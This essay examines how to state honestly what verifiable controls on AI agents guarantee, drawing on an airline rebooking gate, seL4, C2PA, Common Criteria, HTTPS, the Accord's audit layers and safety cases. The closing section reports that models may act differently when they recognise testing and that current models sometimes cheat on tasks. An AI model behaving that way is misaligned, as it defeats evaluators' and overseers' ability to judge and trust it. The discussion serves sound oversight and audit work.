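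Nobody has reviewed the 400 changes outside the gate. The estimate for all 10,000 would be 2.9 per cent if those 400 were all harmless and 6.9 per cent if they were all harmful. The unreviewed changes may well be worse than average, since the airline uses its partners mainly when its own flights are full.

The airline also needs a separate source for the total of 10,000, such as its partners' invoices. The gate's log omits changes made elsewhere, so an airline that took both numbers from the log would always report full coverage. The harm figure depends on what the reviewer counts as harm. A reviewer who counted every unwanted night in a hotel might find 15 harmful changes instead of six, so the airline should define harm before the calls begin and publish the definition with the result.

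With these figures, the airline could make the following claim:

| Part of the claim | The airline's entry |
|---|---|
| Rule and version | Rebooking rule, version 4, in force throughout September; hash published on 31 August |
| Actions covered | The agent's changes in the airline's own booking system, which were 9,600 of 10,000 |
| Who could break the guarantee | Any two of the three administrators who can replace the rule; anyone who steals the gate's signing key; the company that runs the server |
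| Who can check it | The airline's auditor, who can repeat every decision from the log; each passenger, for her own booking only |
| What happens on failure | If the gate can't reach the flight schedule, it refuses the change and refers the passenger to an employee, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. |
| What the airline does not claim | That the schedule was accurate, or that the new flight suited the passenger; the rule makes no exception for children travelling alone |

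The opening hours belong in the table because a passenger refused at midnight would have no flight and nobody to ask. The note about children is more useful than a general warning that no system is perfect, because a parent who reads it will know to phone the airline.

An aviation regulator who read this claim, and who trusted the administrators and the server company, could safely conclude that the agent had followed version 4 in the airline's own system. She would need much more evidence to conclude that the agent treated passengers well.

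### How established schemes state their limits

Developers of some older security schemes already describe them with similar care. seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system, and its developers have proved mathematically that its code matches its specification. They limit that claim to "verified configurations" and list which properties hold on which processors. They report no mismatches with the specification in about 10,000 lines of verified code since they finished the proof in 2009. In the same period they found defects in unverified configurations, including the version for several processor cores, and small ones in every class of unverified code. The contrast is good evidence that the proof works, but the proof doesn't cover customers who install an unverified version, even though it is also called seL4.

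seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what could still go wrong. The proofs take for granted about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines that start the system, and hardware that works correctly and that nobody has tampered with. The developers know one of their assumptions to be false. Their proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the mathematical model of the hardware includes every route by which information could escape, but the model leaves out timing. If a program takes longer to handle one secret than another, a neighbouring program might measure the delay. The proof is still valid, but only for the routes in the model.

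The developers argue that such a list is a strength, because a reviewer can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of reading thousands of lines. They also keep testing the verified code to check whether the specification describes what they wanted. They acknowledge that even a mathematical proof gives "no absolute guarantees about the physical world", where a cosmic ray, for example, can change a number in the computer's memory.

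SLSA, whose format TRACE uses to describe where software came from, is a set of industry guidelines for protecting software while its makers build and distribute it. Its introduction compares the guidelines to the food-safety rules that make a list of ingredients credible, such as clean factories and sealed lids. According to SLSA's section on what the guidelines don't cover, a high level doesn't show that the programmers wrote secure code, doesn't protect against a company that produces malicious software on purpose, and applies to one product but not to the components inside it. A maker of spyware could therefore reach the highest current level for its build process while using components that nobody had checked.

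The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes a standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records of where a photograph or video came from and how people edited it. According to C2PA's explainer, the credentials involve no judgment about whether this information is "true". Checking them establishes only that the record is well formed and unaltered and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. If a photographer hires actors to stage a riot and takes pictures with a camera that signs them, the credentials will pass every check.

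The history can also leave out edits made in programs that don't support credentials, and whoever signs the next version implicitly vouches for those edits. C2PA is open about this, but the explainer also describes a badge or icon to show users that the picture is "authentic and intact". C2PA defines authenticity as a set of facts that a computer can verify as unaltered, but most people who see the word beside a picture of a riot will believe the riot happened.

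Common Criteria certificates come closest to the airline's form. Under this international standard for security products, a manufacturer lists the security functions it claims for its product in a Security Target, and an independent laboratory tests the product against that document at one of seven levels of rigour. Italy's national cybersecurity agency, the Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale (2026), certified a version of Commvault's backup software at the second level in February. Its report gives the version number, the hash of the installer and the operating system used in the tests. The evaluation covered backing up one virtual machine, a simulated computer. The library that does all the encryption was not part of the evaluated product, but it has been validated separately.

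The testers repeated all the developer's tests, added three of their own and tried several attacks. They concluded that the software resists an attacker of basic ability. The agency adds that certification "is not a guarantee that no vulnerabilities exist" and advises customers to keep checking for new ones.

A company can leave out these details when it advertises its certificate. In March 2025 the security company Clavister announced that its "latest AI-powered software" had received a certificate at the fourth level, with additions. Three months later, Clavister (2025) clarified that the AI functions were not part of the Security Target. A customer who had read only the first announcement could reasonably have believed that a laboratory had examined the AI.

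Even a customer who reads the whole certificate may later need to know which components the product contains. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, point out that researchers have found critical flaws in products certified at high levels, including some that let an attacker recover private keys. Working out which other certified products have the same flaw is then hard, because the certification documents are unstructured and don't make clear how products are related. One of these flaws, ROCA, was in the chips of Estonia's identity cards, and in 2017 the government suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 cards.

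### What Aegis promises and what its developer concedes

The paper on Aegis, the gate that holds an agent's outputs to a sealed policy, makes bolder claims than the papers on any of these schemes. Mazzocchetti asks whether the system can act outside the law it was created with and replies, "The answer is always No." He writes that the design removes any dependence on external audit. He also lists people nobody has to rely on, such as privileged developers and moderators, and ends the list with "Only proofs."

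His section on limitations is much more cautious. He writes that turning disputed norms into code may introduce bias, that the validators that approve policy changes might collude, and that the rules for amendment might be badly designed. People still have to write the original policy, decide what counts as evidence and settle conflicts between jurisdictions, so the guarantee depends on them as well as on proofs.

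Filling in the airline's table for Aegis would reveal more points to clarify. The "rule and version" entry is unclear because the paper lists the policy among the components that cannot change after the system starts, but elsewhere describes how a quorum can amend it. For "who could break the guarantee", three of five validating programs can approve a change, and by the paper's own formula the design can tolerate only one faulty or dishonest validator. "Always" should therefore read "as long as no more than one validator is corrupt".

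The entry for failures is also unclear. In the paper's outline of the program, the whole system shuts down whenever an output fails the check, but in its description of the tests, the system can also block or postpone a single output and continue. A bank whose agent serves a thousand customers an hour would need to know which to expect.

A more accurate sentence would replace "always" with the result of the developer's own tests, in which the agent kept to the policy in 98.2 per cent of episodes. The paper's abstract and conclusion already come close to this tone. But someone can easily quote "always No" without the limitations, which take up a page.

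### What people read into a padlock

Even an accurate signal can mislead people who don't know what it means. For decades, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS. This protocol encrypts the connection and checks a certificate for the site's address, so the padlock meant that outsiders could not read what the user sent, but not that the site's owner was honest.

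*It builds trust with the customers*, a 2022 paper by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, reports an online survey of 1,880 people, 89 per cent of whom had misconceptions about the padlock. 9to5Google quotes Google, where the three researchers worked, as saying that only 11 per cent of participants in its 2021 research understood the icon's precise meaning, which is probably the same result. In a smaller British study described in the Deccan Herald, 463 people answered the question. Of these, 63 per cent knew or thought they knew what the padlock meant, but only about 7 per cent gave a correct answer.

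Misreading the padlock can cost people money. Google noted that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate banks and shops to steal passwords, use HTTPS and so displayed the padlock. In 2023 Chrome replaced the icon with a neutral symbol for settings. The surveys didn't measure how much people lost this way, and the effect may be limited, because only 23 to 44 per cent of von Zezschwitz and colleagues' respondents mentioned the padlock when judging whether to trust a site. But those who noticed it said they would hesitate to buy from a shop without one.

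People can also read too much into the absence of a guarantee. In an experiment published in 2023, Kevin Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with and without provenance information. The information often helped participants doubt deceptive pictures and videos. But some participants disbelieved honest media when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid. A newspaper photographer whose software fails to update a credential could therefore lose readers' trust over a true picture. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials.

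### Checks that few people make

A system that anyone can check protects people only if enough of them check it. Many American polling stations use machines that print each voter's choices on paper, so that the voter can read them before a scanner counts the ballot. In 2020 Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether voters would notice misprinted ballots. They set up a realistic polling place with real machines altered to print one wrong choice on every ballot. Of the 241 participants, only 40 per cent looked at their ballots, and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong.

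At that rate, if a machine altered 1,000 votes in a real election, about 66 voters would complain. None of them could prove which button they had pressed, so officials might decide that all 66 had made mistakes. Participants did better when a poll worker reminded them to check the printout and when they had a written list of their choices. The researchers still doubted that these measures would be enough to protect a close election.

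Low rates of checking are less worrying when a single complaint is enough to prompt an investigation. In Estonia, which allows voting over the internet, voters can use a phone to check that the server received the right vote. Roughly one in 20 does so, but the election office would have to investigate even one report of a problem. If an attacker altered 100 votes at random, the chance that none of those voters checked would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. That chance would be higher if the attacker chose people who were unlikely to check.

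The airline's claim should therefore also state how many passengers checked their own bookings and what happened when they reported a problem. Cloudflare took 18 months to find its twelve unauthorised certificates, although it could have found them in public logs at any time.

### An HTTPS for AI governance

*A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a contributor's post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, calls its design "the HTTPS of AI governance". It argues that HTTPS made trust "unnecessary by replacing it with cryptographic proof", and that a similar protocol could do the same for AI.

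The design assumes that the computers running the AI may be hostile. A separate system holds whatever an output needs to take effect, such as a decryption key or the authority to sign a payment. It releases this only after verifying that the approved model ran, that the purpose is authorised and that conditions such as the time, place and sensor readings are acceptable. The design combines the key broker with the policy gate. As with both of those, an application cannot ignore the system as it could ignore advice, because it needs the key to make a payment.

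Browsers using HTTPS still have to trust certificate authorities, however, as the DigiNotar break-in showed. The proposed system would likewise depend on the people who run it, write its conditions and supply its sensor readings. The post lists the refusal of credit among the outputs that need control. If a bank's records confused a solvent woman with a bankrupt person of the same name, the approved model could run for an authorised purpose, meet every condition and still wrongly refuse her a loan.

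The comparison with HTTPS is still good, though it supports a more modest claim. HTTPS does a narrow job very well and has made online shopping much safer, but fraudsters use it too. The post ends by describing its design as a complement to safeguards before and after deployment, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that the design eliminates every dependence on trust. A bank that installed the design should avoid any badge that customers might take for a promise of fair lending.

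### What an outside auditor can add

Most customers can't test a gate themselves, so they may rely on an auditor. An auditor could check that the airline's gate works by submitting 50 forbidden changes, confirming that it refuses them all, and comparing its log with the partners' invoices. She could also examine whether the gate is the right control by asking if a 24-hour limit is sensible, reading complaints and phoning passengers. If she did only the first check, she could truthfully report that the gate worked, even though an estimated 288 changes had harmed passengers.

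The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the one-page agreement of September 2026, concentrates on whether controls operate. The National Law Review describes four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking that nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that these controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
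3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports.

The second and third layers can catch a company that neglects its own rules. Without them, management would be the only judge of its own work. But the Accord does not specify in detail what the auditor must test.

The National Law Review lists other omissions. The Accord doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor, require auditors to have any qualifications or oblige a company to publish the results, so the public may have to accept the company's word that it passed. It also doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. It imposes no penalties, although it suggests that legislators might later turn the steps into law.

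Some states have gone beyond voluntary promises. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use third parties to assess risks. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own framework, with fines of up to $1 million. A laboratory in California might therefore break the law if it announced "we followed our release rule" knowing that its software had checked only a list of keys and a signed number.

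An auditor examining whether the controls are right needs the developer's reasons for choosing them. OpenAI asked in an earlier report on verifiable claims what standards a regulator should use to judge a self-driving car company's safety claims. It has also called for safety cases, which offer one answer. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under particular conditions. British regulators already require them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

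The laboratory would have to argue that releasing the model that scored 3.1 per cent would not give computer criminals substantial help. It would need to show that the test requests resembled real attacks, that the testers used the public version, and that a score below 5 per cent meant little harm at the expected number of requests. The signatures and hashes would support only part of this argument.

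A developer can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. Outside reviewers therefore need enough time to examine a safety case and enough independence to reject it.

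### What the evaluators doubt

The people who test AI models are often unsure how much they can conclude from their results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, says the difficulty grows when evaluators move from a single model to a system of many agents, because more things can vary and change the result.

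A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. If he is right, an auditor could find that a gate operates perfectly and that the model passes every test, and still know little about how the model will behave after the audit. A gate that blocks dangerous actions would still be somewhat useful, because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well, but its designers would have to know which actions are dangerous.

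Evaluators are also short of time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine Astra before its public release, but it received four. It had already reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

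Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power and wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. When the companies signed the Accord, NPR reported that no such law yet existed, and that the EU's AI Act recommended but did not require outside evaluation for large developers.

Money and access can also affect independence. In September, Anthropic gave evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access similar to what its employees have, but Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's products. METR, which accepts no payment from AI companies, discloses that free use of their models and access to unreleased ones still give it a reason to keep relations "cordial". Such disclosures help readers decide whether to look for a second opinion, though they don't prove that anyone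 softened a finding.

Despite these doubts, Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, considers the tests' results among the best evidence available about the safety of AI systems. Mallen also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond it. So that others can judge such findings, an auditor should report which version she tested, how many days she had, what the company would not let her see and who paid her. If the laboratory's auditor had four days with a model that could recognise her tests, then even if every signature on her score of 3.1 per cent is valid, the managers should treat that score as a reason to keep testing.
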